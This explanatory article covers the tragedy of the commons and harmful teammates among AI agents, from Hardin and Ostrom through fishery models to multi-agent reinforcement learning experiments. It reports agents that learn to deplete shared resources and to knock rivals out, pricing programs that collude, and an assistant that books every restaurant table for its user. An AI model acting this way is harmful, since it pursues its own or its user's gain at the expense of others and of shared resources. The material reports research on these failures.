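# The tragedy of the commons among learning AI agents, and how one agent can harm its teammates

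## Shared resources, teams and learning agents

The tragedy of the commons occurs when the users of a shared resource, each choosing separately, overuse or ruin it, and all of them lose. Economists and ecologists developed the idea for pastures, fisheries and groundwater. It also applies to computer programs that share resources such as processor time or network capacity. An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Several AI agents, each doing well by its own measure, can together ruin something that all of them need. A single agent can also, by accident or on purpose, cause heavy losses to others that are trying to cooperate. Researchers study both harms using concepts from economics, game theory and machine learning.

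### The pasture and the payoff table

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep others out of and that shrinks as each user takes from it. Fish in a lake, groundwater and forests are examples. A loaf of bread is not, because its owner can lock it in a cupboard, and neither is a weather forecast, because listeners don't use it up. The combination of the two properties causes trouble because nobody can reserve a share of what everyone is depleting.

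The English economist William Forster Lloyd explained the problem in lectures published in 1833. A farmer whose own field already has as many cattle as it can feed gains nothing by adding a cow, because whatever it eats, the farmer's other cows lose. On a common pasture, the extra cow eats grass that would have fed everyone's cattle, so its owner gains the whole cow but bears only a small part of the loss. Each owner therefore keeps adding cattle past the point at which a prudent farmer would stop on enclosed land. The neighbours' share of the loss is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit of an agent's action that falls on others and does not enter the agent's own reward.

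Garrett Hardin, an American ecologist, gave the problem its name in a 1968 essay in *Science*. He was mainly worried about human population growth, and concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Hardin did not trust conscience to prevent this, because appeals to conscience restrain only the people who have one and leave the shared resource to everyone else. He proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" instead.

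Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the textbook section *14.8 Social Impact*, put numbers on the problem. Each of 100 people can drive a petrol car or walk. Driving is worth 10 to the driver and does 100 units of damage to the environment, which comes to 1 unit for each person. Walking is worth 1 to the walker and does no damage. The payoffs to any one person then depend on how many of the other 99 drive:

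| Others who drive | Payoff from walking | Payoff from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | −49 | −41 |
| 99 | −98 | −90 |

In every row, driving has a payoff 8 higher than walking. So people who care only about their own payoff all drive, and each gets −90. If all had walked, each would have got 1. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do.

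Universal driving is also an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. A person who switched to walking alone would drop from −90 to −98. Universal walking is not an equilibrium, since anyone could go from 1 to 9 by driving. A coordinator, meaning one agent that decides for all 100 people, would still choose walking, because it would weigh the full 100 units of damage each driver causes against that driver's gain. The table leaves out regrowth, which matters a great deal for pastures and fisheries because what users leave today determines how much can grow back for tomorrow.

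### When users avoid the ruin

Hardin's pasture had no rules. Critics have objected that law controlled who could use the historical English commons and how, and that the system lasted for hundreds of years. Hardin later remarked that his essay's title should have referred to the *unmanaged* commons.

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent decades collecting evidence on how real communities manage shared resources. Ostrom's group screened more than 500 case studies and coded those with enough detail to compare. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where, and 11 had no organisation at all. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers managed themselves, 18 performed well. Later work in Nepal, which grew to cover 229 irrigation systems, found that farmer-run systems generally outperformed government-run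 ones. These counts refute the claim that users are always trapped, but they cannot give the true rate of success because published case studies are not a random sample of the world's commons.

Ostrom looked for specific rules that worked everywhere but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The long-lived systems did share broader features. They had clear boundaries around the resource and its legitimate users, and most of the people affected had a say in the rules. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties started very low and rose for repeat offenders.

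Laboratory experiments by Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker isolated some of the causes. Eight people divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return depended on what everyone put in. Standard theory predicted that the group would put 64 tokens into the shared resource, although putting in 36 would have earned them far more. When the subjects could not communicate, they put in even more than 64. When they could talk face to face between rounds, they often agreed on a lower level and kept to it, although nobody enforced the promises. Letting subjects fine one another without discussion helped less, because they fined so much that the cost reduced the gains. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the possible total after deducting fines.

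A rule imposed from outside can protect a shared resource less well than discussion among its users. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues ran a similar exercise with forest users in ten Colombian villages. Participants in five villages could discuss their choices. The other five villages got a regulation that set the ideal amount of time in the forest, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Participants under the regulation took more from the forest than those who could talk.

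Ostrom concluded that the pessimistic theory holds up fairly well when users do not know one another and cannot communicate, and poorly otherwise. AI agents that learn separately start out in those unfavourable conditions unless a designer gives them rules or a way to communicate.

### Agents that learn

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total of present and future rewards, often with less weight on later ones.

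With several agents, the environment still has a single state *s*, but the next state now depends on what all of them do. Each agent *i* has its own policy and its own reward, *Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)*, where *a₁* to *aₙ* are the actions of all *n* agents. In a simulated fishery, for example, the state could be the number of fish in the water, an action could be the size of a catch, and an agent's reward could be the number of fish it catches. A large catch leaves fewer fish, which lowers every agent's future rewards, but the agent that made the catch has a reason to avoid only its own share of that loss.

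The simplest way to train such a group is independent learning, in which each agent improves its own policy from its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. A well-known weakness is that the others are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing, and the mathematical guarantees that a lone learner will settle on a good policy no longer hold. In a commons, a more basic problem is that no agent's reward includes the others' losses, which would remain true even if learning went perfectly. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) studied independent learners in an apple-harvesting game.

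A designer can also give all the agents one shared reward, so that *R₁* = *R₂* = … = *Rₙ*. This makes them a team in the strict sense. None can gain at the others' expense, so the incentive behind the social dilemma disappears. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that symmetric goals are not enough to make agents a team. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals but are rivals. They are a team only if they win or lose the prize together.

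Teams that share a reward can still fail. An agent may be unable to tell whose action lowered the reward, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Agents can also each follow a sensible plan that clashes with the others' plans. Hammond's group demonstrated this with copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already old by then. They trained one copy to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. In 40 simulated scenes, the specialised pair failed to clear a path 31 times, while unspecialised copies failed twice. The specialists failed because their conventions clashed, although neither had anything to gain from blocking the vehicle.

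### Ruin by everyone and loss through one member

The driving example also separates the two harms. Suppose 99 people walk and one drives. The driver's payoff rises from 1 to 9 and each walker's falls from 1 to 0, so one member's choice cuts the group's total by 91 percent, from 100 to 9.

Now suppose that all 100 drive, for a total of −9,000. If one of them switches to walking, the total improves by the same 91 units, to −8,909, but that is now only 1 percent of the improvement needed to reach 100, the total if everyone walked. Everyone in this group behaves the same way, so removing any one of them would not solve the problem.

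When members' ordinary conduct ruins a shared resource, the rules or rewards have to change for everyone, but when one member causes the loss, it may be enough to identify that member and correct, contain or exclude it. The remedy also depends on why the member causes the loss. A defector takes more or gives less than would serve the group, usually because it benefits from doing so. A faulty agent does wrong work, through error or by design. An adversarial teammate acts or reports in ways meant to lower the team's result. A tax on overuse might restrain a defector, but it would not stop an agent from unknowingly passing on a wrong calculation.

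### The idea in AI research

Turner (1993) brought Hardin's argument into AI in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, when researchers still called groups of cooperating programs "distributed AI". Turner argued that rational agents doom a shared resource when they use it near its capacity, and that artificial agents would too. The solutions Turner discussed came largely from the debate about natural resources: conventions of use, privatisation, and Hardin's mutually agreed coercion.

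Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, argued that the problem can arise even when a designer builds every agent for the same purpose. Each program in a large distributed system acts on local information, which may be late or wrong, so the programs can do too little of the work that benefits all of them whether or not they contribute. A designer's overall goal is therefore a weaker safeguard than a reward that every agent shares and can observe.

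Such cases break an assumption that designers of multi-agent systems rely on all the time. *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (Jensen and Lesser, 2002) calls it the local improvement assumption: if all other agents perform as before, an improvement in one agent's performance improves the performance of the whole system. The paper defines a social pathology as an interaction between two or more agents in which local improvements fail to improve the system.

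Their example of a commons is a computer processor with a capacity of 100 units. Each agent that runs on it uses up 2 units in switching between tasks. Ten agents leave 80 units for useful work, exactly the 8 that each of them needs. An eleventh agent raises the switching overhead to 22 units and cuts the useful work to 78. If the agents share that equally, each gets about 7.1 units. The newcomer gains about 7.1 units, a local improvement, but the other ten together lose about 9.1. This kind of loss requires only a resource in full use and a small overhead for each extra user, not a stock that runs down and has to regrow.

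Jensen and Lesser described three further pathologies:

- Lock-in: agents gain by conforming to one another, until the system has lost the variety it needs to adapt.
- Cycling: each agent's change prompts a change by another, as in an arms race, and none ends up better off.
- Blocking: an agent occupies a role that another arrangement would fill better.

Jensen and Lesser also noted the opposite of a tragedy, in which an agent helps both itself and the system, for instance by posting its findings where all can read them. The local improvement assumption would always hold if no agent's actions could affect another's performance, but then the agents could not help one another either, which defeats the purpose of having several. They set aside computer viruses and badly designed measures of an agent's performance as simpler violations of the assumption, so their work leaves out much of the harm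 that a single bad teammate does.

Hammond and colleagues offer a broader scheme in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. They sort failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as with the two driving models. Conflict occurs when agents whose goals partly differ reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. This definition includes the depletion of a common resource as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high. After petrol stations in Germany adopted such programs, margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28 percent.

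In this scheme, the tragedy of the commons clearly falls under conflict. Harm from one team member is also conflict if that member has goals of its own, but it is miscoordination if the member shares the team's goal and follows an incompatible plan. Failures that occur because an agent is incompetent, or because an attacker has taken it over, fit none of the three types, and Hammond and colleagues treat them separately, as risk factors.

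They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But they warn that conflict may get worse, because a more capable agent can pursue its user's interest despite obstacles that used to protect everyone else. They give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest.

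## How separate users over-extract from a renewable stock

The users of a renewable stock face the same social dilemma as the drivers, except that the stock regrows. Economists, working mainly on fisheries, have modeled how much more separate users take than a coordinator would, and how this excess grows with the number of users.

### Regrowth and the largest lasting catch

Most fishery models start from logistic growth. Let *B* be the stock, *K* the largest stock the environment can support, and *r* the growth rate of a small population with plenty of room. In each period the stock grows by

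*rB*(1 − *B*/*K*).

A small stock adds few fish because few are there to breed, and a stock near its carrying capacity *K* adds few because food and space run short. Growth peaks at *B* = *K*/2, where it equals *rK*/4. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that regrowth can replace every period.

A catch below the maximum sustainable level can match regrowth at two different stock sizes. Three quarters of the maximum catch, for instance, matches regrowth when the stock is at three quarters of *K* and when it is at one quarter. A steady catch is therefore poor evidence that a stock is safe, because at the lower size a small further drop cuts regrowth below the catch and the stock keeps falling.

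### Open access uses up the surplus

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced the troubles of fisheries to the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". Rent here means the revenue left after all costs, including what the boats and crews could have earned elsewhere. If anyone may fish, any surplus attracts more vessels. These reduce the stock, so each vessel catches less, and entry stops only when the surplus is gone.

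Economists combine this argument with logistic growth in the Gordon–Schaefer model. Each vessel catches a fixed fraction *q* of the stock *B*, so *f* vessels catch *qfB*. In the long run the catch must equal regrowth, which gives *B* = *K*(1 − *qf*/*r*). If fish sell at price *p* and a vessel costs *c* to run, a vessel breaks even when *pqB* = *c*. Open access therefore leaves a stock of *c*/(*pq*).

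FAO's *Bioeconomic Models*, a text from the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through a fishery with *r* = 0.36 and *K* = 3.5 million tonnes. Each vessel catches 0.04 percent of the stock a year and costs $30,000, and fish sell for $60 a tonne. The formulas give these long-run results:

| Fleet | Vessels | Stock (million tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Yearly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
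| Largest surplus | 289 | 2.38 | 275,000 | $7.8 million |
| Largest catch | 450 | 1.75 | 315,000 | $5.4 million |
| Open access | 578 | 1.25 | 289,000 | 0 |

Open access puts twice as many vessels on the water as the most profitable fleet, for 5 percent more fish.

If one more vessel joins a fleet of 450, it catches about 700 tonnes worth $42,000, which is $12,000 more than it costs, so joining is profitable. But the fleet's sustainable catch is already at its peak, so those 700 tonnes come out of what the other vessels would have caught. Lloyd's extra cow likewise ate grass that the neighbours' cattle would have eaten.

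The open-access stock is *c*/(*pq*), so more fish remain when fishing is more expensive. If costs are high enough, vessels stop entering before the catch reaches its maximum. If fishing costs nothing, the formula gives a stock of zero. The zero-cost case matters for software agents because sending one more request to a shared service may cost an agent almost nothing.

The model simplifies by assuming that the stock responds at once to fishing and that *q* never changes, although better equipment raises *q*. Its prediction that some fish always survive fails for a species that needs a stock larger than *c*/(*pq*) to remain viable. A real fleet also doesn't move smoothly to its resting point. In FAO's version of the model, where vessels enter and leave gradually, the fleet grows past 630 vessels before it shrinks, and takes about 50 years to settle.

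A single owner can also fish a stock down if it cares little about the future. In *Maximizing the Present Value of Resource Rent in a Gordon-Schaefer Model* (Eide, 2011), the outcome ranges from the fleet with the largest surplus, if the owner values future income as highly as today's, to the same result as open access, if the owner gives the future no weight. In FAO's fishery, an owner that discounts the future by 10 percent a year would keep a stock of about 2.2 million tonnes, not far below the 2.38 million that a fully patient owner would keep.

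### A fishery whose users plan ahead

In Gordon's argument, fishers respond only to current profit. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, examined whether two users would limit their catch if both looked ahead and took account of each other. *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) sets out the same game for any number of users, *N*.

Each period starts with a stock *x*. The users take their catches and leave an amount *y*, which becomes *y* to the power *a* by the start of the next period, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The stock is measured in units that make an unfished stock settle at 1. A user's reward for a catch *c* is log *c*, so each extra fish is worth less than the one before. Users discount future rewards by a factor *b* per period. If *b* = 0.9, a reward one period away counts for 90 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward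 two periods away counts for 81 percent as much.

An equilibrium in which every user takes the same fixed fraction of the stock follows in four steps.

1. Suppose the stock is 1 percent larger today. This period's catch is then 1 percent larger, next period's *a* percent, the one after that *a*² percent, and so on. With discounting, the effects add up to 1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *ab*). The value of a stock *x* to a user is therefore log *x*/(1 − *ab*) plus a constant.
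2. Catching slightly more is worth 1/*c* per unit now. Leaving that unit in the water is worth *ab*/((1 − *ab*)*y*), through the larger stock next period.
3. A user that has chosen its best catch is indifferent between the two, so *y* = *c* × *ab*/(1 − *ab*).
4. Everyone catches the same amount, so *x* = *Nc* + *y*. Combining this with step 3 gives the share of the stock that the users leave: *y*/*x* = *ab*/(*N* − (*N* − 1)*ab*).

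A single owner (*N* = 1) leaves a share *ab* of the stock. A coordinator would leave the same share for any number of users and divide the catch equally, because dividing by *N* lowers each user's log reward by the same constant under every plan and so doesn't change which plan is best.

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9, *ab* is 0.45. When the stock has stopped changing, the results are:

| Users | Share left each period | Stock | Total catch per period | Catch per user |
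|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.450 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 7.6% | 0.076 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

The maximum sustainable yield in this fishery is 0.25, and the single owner lands almost all of it. Ten users fish much harder but together land 28 percent as much as the single owner. They overfish even though all ten know how the stock regrows and are exactly as patient as the owner.

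The stock in this example never quite disappears, because this form of regrowth is very fast when few fish remain. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, also considered a stock that grows by a constant percentage. If that growth is 20 percent per period and *b* is still 0.9, a single owner leaves 90 percent of the stock each time, and it grows by a net 8 percent a period. Two users leave 82 percent, and the stock instead shrinks by about 2 percent a period until nothing is left. With four users, it shrinks by 17 percent a period.

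The decline in total catch does not depend on Levhari and Mirman's formula either. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) models fish that spread through space and regrow logistically. As the number of users rises, the total catch in one of its equilibria falls towards zero.

### Why one user's restraint does not pay

A user that leaves a fish in the water gives up the whole fish but gets only part of the return, because the others also catch more when the stock is larger next period. Amir and Nannerup's derivation for two users accounts for this loss with a separate factor, one minus the share that the rival takes. In the example above, the factor is 65 percent. Extending the derivation to more users gives a factor of 38 percent for four users and 17 percent for ten.

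Suppose one of the four users takes only its share under the coordinator's plan, 13.75 percent of the stock instead of 20.8 percent, while the other three keep taking 20.8 percent each. Its catch immediately falls by a third. The stock then recovers from 0.170 to 0.240, but this user still catches 6 percent less than before, while each of the others catches 41 percent more. The group's total catch rises by 29 percent, and the other three users get all of the increase.

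Amir and Nannerup also considered users who each fix their whole schedule of future catches at the start and cannot adjust it as the stock changes. If one user leaves a fish, the others do not catch more in response, so that user gets the full return from leaving it. Users acting separately then choose exactly the coordinator's plan. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could require such binding plans, but they warn that the result holds only if the stock has no random shocks and users affect one another only through the stock.

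The damage in this model comes from rivals who adjust their catch to the stock they see. Reinforcement learning usually trains policies that do this. Of the arrangements Amir and Nannerup compared, fixed reactions to the current stock produced the worst overuse.

### The price of anarchy

In computer science, the price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when nobody coordinates it. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, define it as the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the group could achieve. They first published the idea in 1999, for traffic on computer networks. When a lower result is better, as with network delay, a ratio of 1 means separate choices do no harm, and a ratio of 2 means they can double the delay.

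In the simplest case studied by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If each picks a link by tossing a coin, neither can do better by favouring one link, so this is an equilibrium. Both pick the same link half the time, so the busier link carries 1.5 units on average, whereas a coordinator would keep it at 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 1.5 is the worst possible ratio of equilibrium load to coordinated load on the busier of two identical links, however many agents use them. The worst ratio keeps rising slowly as more links are added.

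For a fishery the ratio is inverted, because a larger catch is better. The coordinator's long-run catch is about 1.8 times that of four separate users and 3.5 times that of ten. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because separate users take large catches early on while they run the stock down. If we include every period and discount later ones, four users would need catches about 1.5 times as large in every period to be as well off as under the coordinator, and ten users would need catches 2.6 times as large. But the derivation above gives only one equilibrium, and there may be worse ones, so the true price of anarchy could be higher.

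The measure has two further weaknesses for learning agents. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) point out in *D3C* that computing it exactly is intractable in general, because it requires finding both the best outcome and the worst equilibrium. They instead had agents estimate it from the small range of behaviour they pass through in training. Roughgarden (2015) notes in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that a bound on the price of anarchy is meaningful only if the players reach an equilibrium, so agents that are still learning may do better or worse.

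### When patient users preserve the stock

Self-interested users need not overuse a stock. Dutta and Sundaram (1993) showed this in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, which studied all the equilibria in which users react only to the current stock, in games like Levhari and Mirman's. They gave an example in which users take *less* than would be best for them. Such an equilibrium can arise when everyone takes little while the stock stays above some level and takes heavily once it falls below, so no user wants to push it below that level. The stock survives, though the outcome is still never as good for the users as the best plan.

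*Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* proves that a game with a sufficiently productive resource has infinitely many memoryless equilibria. All of them involve overuse, but some keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough users, everyone taking as much as possible is also an equilibrium. Knowing that agents are selfish and share a resource is therefore not enough to predict what will happen to it.

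In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) shows that the users of Levhari and Mirman's fishery can do better if they take past behaviour into account. They can agree on a moderate catch and threaten to return permanently to the equilibrium in the table if anyone takes more. The threat is credible because, once everyone has returned to that equilibrium, no single user gains by catching less.

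Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, *b*. Under the coordinator's plan for four users, a cheat would take 32 percent of the stock instead of 13.75 percent for one period, then get the lower catches in every later period. With *a* = 0.5, the threat can sustain the coordinator's plan if *b* is at least about 0.55 for two users, 0.59 for four and 0.62 for ten. The users with *b* = 0.9, who ruined their fishery when they looked only at the stock, are more than patient enough for the threat to preserve it.

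Folk theorems in game theory show that when players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, the threat of later punishment can support cooperation that would otherwise collapse. According to *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, a substantial literature has established such results for shared resources under certain conditions, including that users can detect cheating. But mutual overuse is also an equilibrium, and the theorems give no reason to expect that agents who start out selfish will move from overuse to cooperation.

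### Incentives or short-sightedness

A shared stock may collapse because each user is doing the best it can for itself given what the others do. It may also collapse because the users give too little weight to the future, and would do better even by their own standards if they took less. An observer cannot tell which has happened from the record of the stock alone. In the fishery with *a* = 0.5, four users with a discount factor of 0.9 leave 17 percent of the stock each period, and so does a single owner with a discount factor of 0.34, so the stock follows the same path in both cases.

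An experimenter can separate the explanations by giving one agent the whole stock. A patient agent with no rivals will leave 45 percent of it. If the agent still depletes the stock, rivalry cannot be the reason.

In another test, the experimenter keeps the group intact, holds the other agents' policies fixed, and searches for a policy that would earn one agent more reward over the whole run. If that agent would earn more by taking less, the group is not in equilibrium, and the agent is making a mistake by its own measure. If no other policy would earn it more, the incentives are enough to explain the overuse. The experimenter must decide how much future rewards count. For a reinforcement learner, the designer sets a discount factor, but a language-model agent instructed in plain words has no such number.

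*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents with computed self-interested users at several discount factors. In the simulation, four users draw on a shared energy reserve that regrows logistically. The computed users preserved the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95, even when energy was scarce, but depleted it at 0.90. Language-model agents in the same setting also depleted it, so they behaved like impatient users. The comparison does not show why they did so, since poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth would also lead to depletion. It also does not rule out incentives as the cause, even for patient agents, because the calculation finds only one approximate equilibrium for each discount factor, and a game of this kind may have others in which patient users drain the reserve.

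Over-extraction by separate users needs a different remedy from over-extraction by an impatient single owner. Raising the single owner's discount factor from 0.34 to 0.9 increases the share of the stock it leaves from 17 to 45 percent. Four users who react only to the stock and already have a discount factor of 0.9 also leave 17 percent, but perfect patience would increase that only to 20 percent. They need a way to make restraint worthwhile, such as a binding plan or a credible penalty for taking too much.

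## How trial-and-error learning depletes a shared resource

The users in Levhari and Mirman's fishery know how the stock regrows and can calculate their best catch. A reinforcement learner starts without this knowledge and has to learn by acting both how to harvest and how its harvesting affects the stock. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat and colleagues studied twelve such learners sharing one resource. Many later experiments use versions of their game.

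### The apple game

The game takes place on a grid, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Once an agent has taken an apple, another can grow in the same place. The chance of this at each time step depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if the neighbours stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
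| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

A thinned-out patch recovers slowly, and a bare patch stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The group therefore does best if its members always leave some apples in each patch, but an agent that leaves an apple may lose it to another.

Each agent sees only the part of the map around and ahead of it. It can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target can't collect apples while it is out of the game, and aiming takes time the shooter could have used to harvest.

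A single agent's reward says little about the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures. For *N* agents and an episode of *T* steps, let *Rᵢ* be the total reward of agent *i*. The measures, averaged over episodes, are:

- Efficiency, *U* = Σ*Rᵢ*/*T*: the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality, *E* = 1 − ΣΣ|*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*|/(2*N*Σ*Rᵢ*), where the double sum runs over all agents *i* and *j*: one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if everyone collects the same amount, and 1/12 if one agent of twelve collects everything.
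- Sustainability, *S* = Σ*tᵢ*/*N*, where *tᵢ* is the average time step at which agent *i* collects its apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a harvest that runs out early gives much less.
- Peace, *P* = (*NT* − *X*)/*T*, where *X* is the total number of steps that agents spend out of the game after a hit: the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents it is 12 if nobody gets hit.

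### From plenty to collapse

As a control, Perolat and colleagues trained one agent alone on a small map, where even a player moving at random sometimes takes every apple. The agent's harvest rose steadily during training, and its route came close to the best possible one, which collects apples efficiently and leaves enough to regrow. An agent trained this way can therefore learn that leaving some apples increases its harvest, at least when no one else can take them. The control is not exact because the twelve agents played on a larger map, which no single agent could clear of apples alone.

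Training the twelve agents together produced three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents were poor harvesters. They began by moving at random and picked up apples when they happened to reach them, so the stock stayed high. The group's harvest was already close to its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches and not to fire the beam, because removing a rival gained them nothing while apples were plentiful.

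From about episode 900, the agents harvested so fast that the apples had no time to regrow. In a recorded episode from the worst period, they stripped the whole map of apples by about step 500. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. Each agent had become more skilled, but all of them were worse off, a kind of interaction that Jensen and Lesser called a social pathology.

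The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500. Agents had learned that when apples are scarce, removing a rival leaves more for the shooter. They gradually learned to fire even when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose until both slightly exceeded their levels at the start of training.

The harvest recovered because fewer agents were collecting apples at any one time. In the fishery models, too, fewer users leave more of the stock, but here the agents reduced the number of users by force. Perolat and colleagues checked this by repeating the training with the beam disabled. The agents then often used up the apples before the episode was over, and sustainability ended considerably lower than with the beam.

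It is unclear how reliably the three phases occur. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the work, asked how many runs the training curves averaged over, but the paper gives no number.

### Territory and fighting

An agent that can keep others out of a patch gets the full benefit of leaving apples in it. To test whether a learning agent would exploit this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. Across repeated runs, the armed agent stayed in a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. It drove rivals out of its territory and generally kept a healthy stock of apples there. The eleven unarmed agents had most of the map to themselves and stripped it of apples.

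In another set of runs, all twelve agents had the beam, and walls divided the map into regions. When each region had a single entrance, the harvest became very unequal, because the first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the apples for a long time. This early lead eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but the other agents never caught up if apples were more densely packed in one region. On maps with several entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no lasting advantage.

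Perolat and colleagues also measured whether fighting increases an agent's reward. They mixed trained policies that used the beam with trained policies that did not, in every proportion, and recorded the reward each kind earned. Late in training, the fighting policy earned more than the peaceful one whatever the other agents did. If agents can choose only between these two policies, the equilibrium is therefore for all twelve to fight. The group earned most with seven peaceful agents and five fighters, although the NIPS reviewer thought the plotted curve peaked at six of each. In either case, the agents have a reason to fight more than is good for the group, and the group loses some of the harvest even after the recovery.

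### What the learning rule leaves out

The agents in this experiment used Q-learning. Each agent *i* has a neural network that estimates *Qᵢ*(*o*, *a*), the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action *a* after observing *o* and then acts as well as it knows how. After each step, training moves that estimate towards

*rᵢ* + *γ* max *Qᵢ*(*o*′, *b*),

where *rᵢ* is the reward the agent has just received, *γ* is the discount factor, *o*′ is its new observation, and the maximum is over its possible next actions *b*. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The rest of the time it acts at random, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

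This formula includes only the agent's own reward. Suppose that leaving the last apple in a patch would allow six more to grow, after discounting. A lone agent would leave it, because six apples are better than one. But if twelve agents are equally likely to pick each of the six, each agent can expect only half an apple from leaving the last one, so it eats it. The group loses five apples, but the agent has maximized its own expected reward, and further training on accurate estimates would only reinforce the choice.

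Most recent studies use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. After an action, the learner adds up the discounted rewards that followed and subtracts the total it had expected. Training makes the action more likely in similar situations if this difference, known as the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method of this kind, limits how far one update can change the policy. It still leaves out the costs to other agents, because it sums only the agent's own rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about later refinements, which reduce the noise in these estimates but still optimise each agent's own return.

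The other agents' learning also makes an agent's experience misleading. During the first 900 episodes, an agent learns that taking apples quickly earns reward and that more soon grow, which is true until the other eleven get better at collecting them. The agent also cannot tell from its rewards who emptied a patch. If it happens to spare some apples during the collapse, a rival will probably take them, and the agent will learn that sparing apples is useless. That lesson is accurate while the others stay greedy, but it keeps the agent from finding out what would happen if everyone held back.

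Discounting could also contribute to the collapse. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Perolat and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent. An agent therefore has little reason early in an episode to save apples for the end. But the lone agent's success suggests that discounting alone is not enough to cause a collapse.

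### Collapse is common and recovery is rare

Later experiments have reproduced the collapse with other learning methods, maps and group sizes. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained five agents with A3C, an older policy-gradient method. Agents trained to maximize only their own reward did not reach a good outcome for the group.

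In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), seven PPO agents caused a severe collapse. Their total reward was 211 per episode, at one point per apple, and they ate the apples at step 46 of 1,000 on average. The total varied very little across eight training runs. The map could have supported a much larger harvest, since agents whose training also took account of the others' rewards reached a total of 744. Rewards among the purely selfish agents were very equal, with the poorest earning 28 against an average of 30, so a high equality score does not show that the resource is healthy.

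In both of these experiments, the beam took 50 points from its target and 1 point from the shooter, but it did not remove anyone. Agents that were hit kept harvesting, so the group could not shrink as it did in Perolat's game, where having fewer agents allowed the harvest to recover. We would therefore expect these agents not to recover, as happened, but whether PPO agents would recover if they could remove one another remains open.

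*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt several such games to run on graphics processors, which made training at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot, an earlier collection of multi-agent games. On an open map, PPO agents earned a return of 67 when each received its own reward and 420 when all received the group's reward. On average, fewer than one apple remained on the map under individual rewards and about 24 under the shared reward.

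Two more of their maps put the apples in rooms with one or two entrances, which agents could defend with a beam that sent intruders back to a starting point. Walls and a beam had helped Perolat's agents claim territory, but the PPO agents did about as badly here as on the open map, with returns of 71 and 69. However, apples grew back more slowly in this version, with at most a 2.5 percent chance per step, so mistakes took longer to repair.

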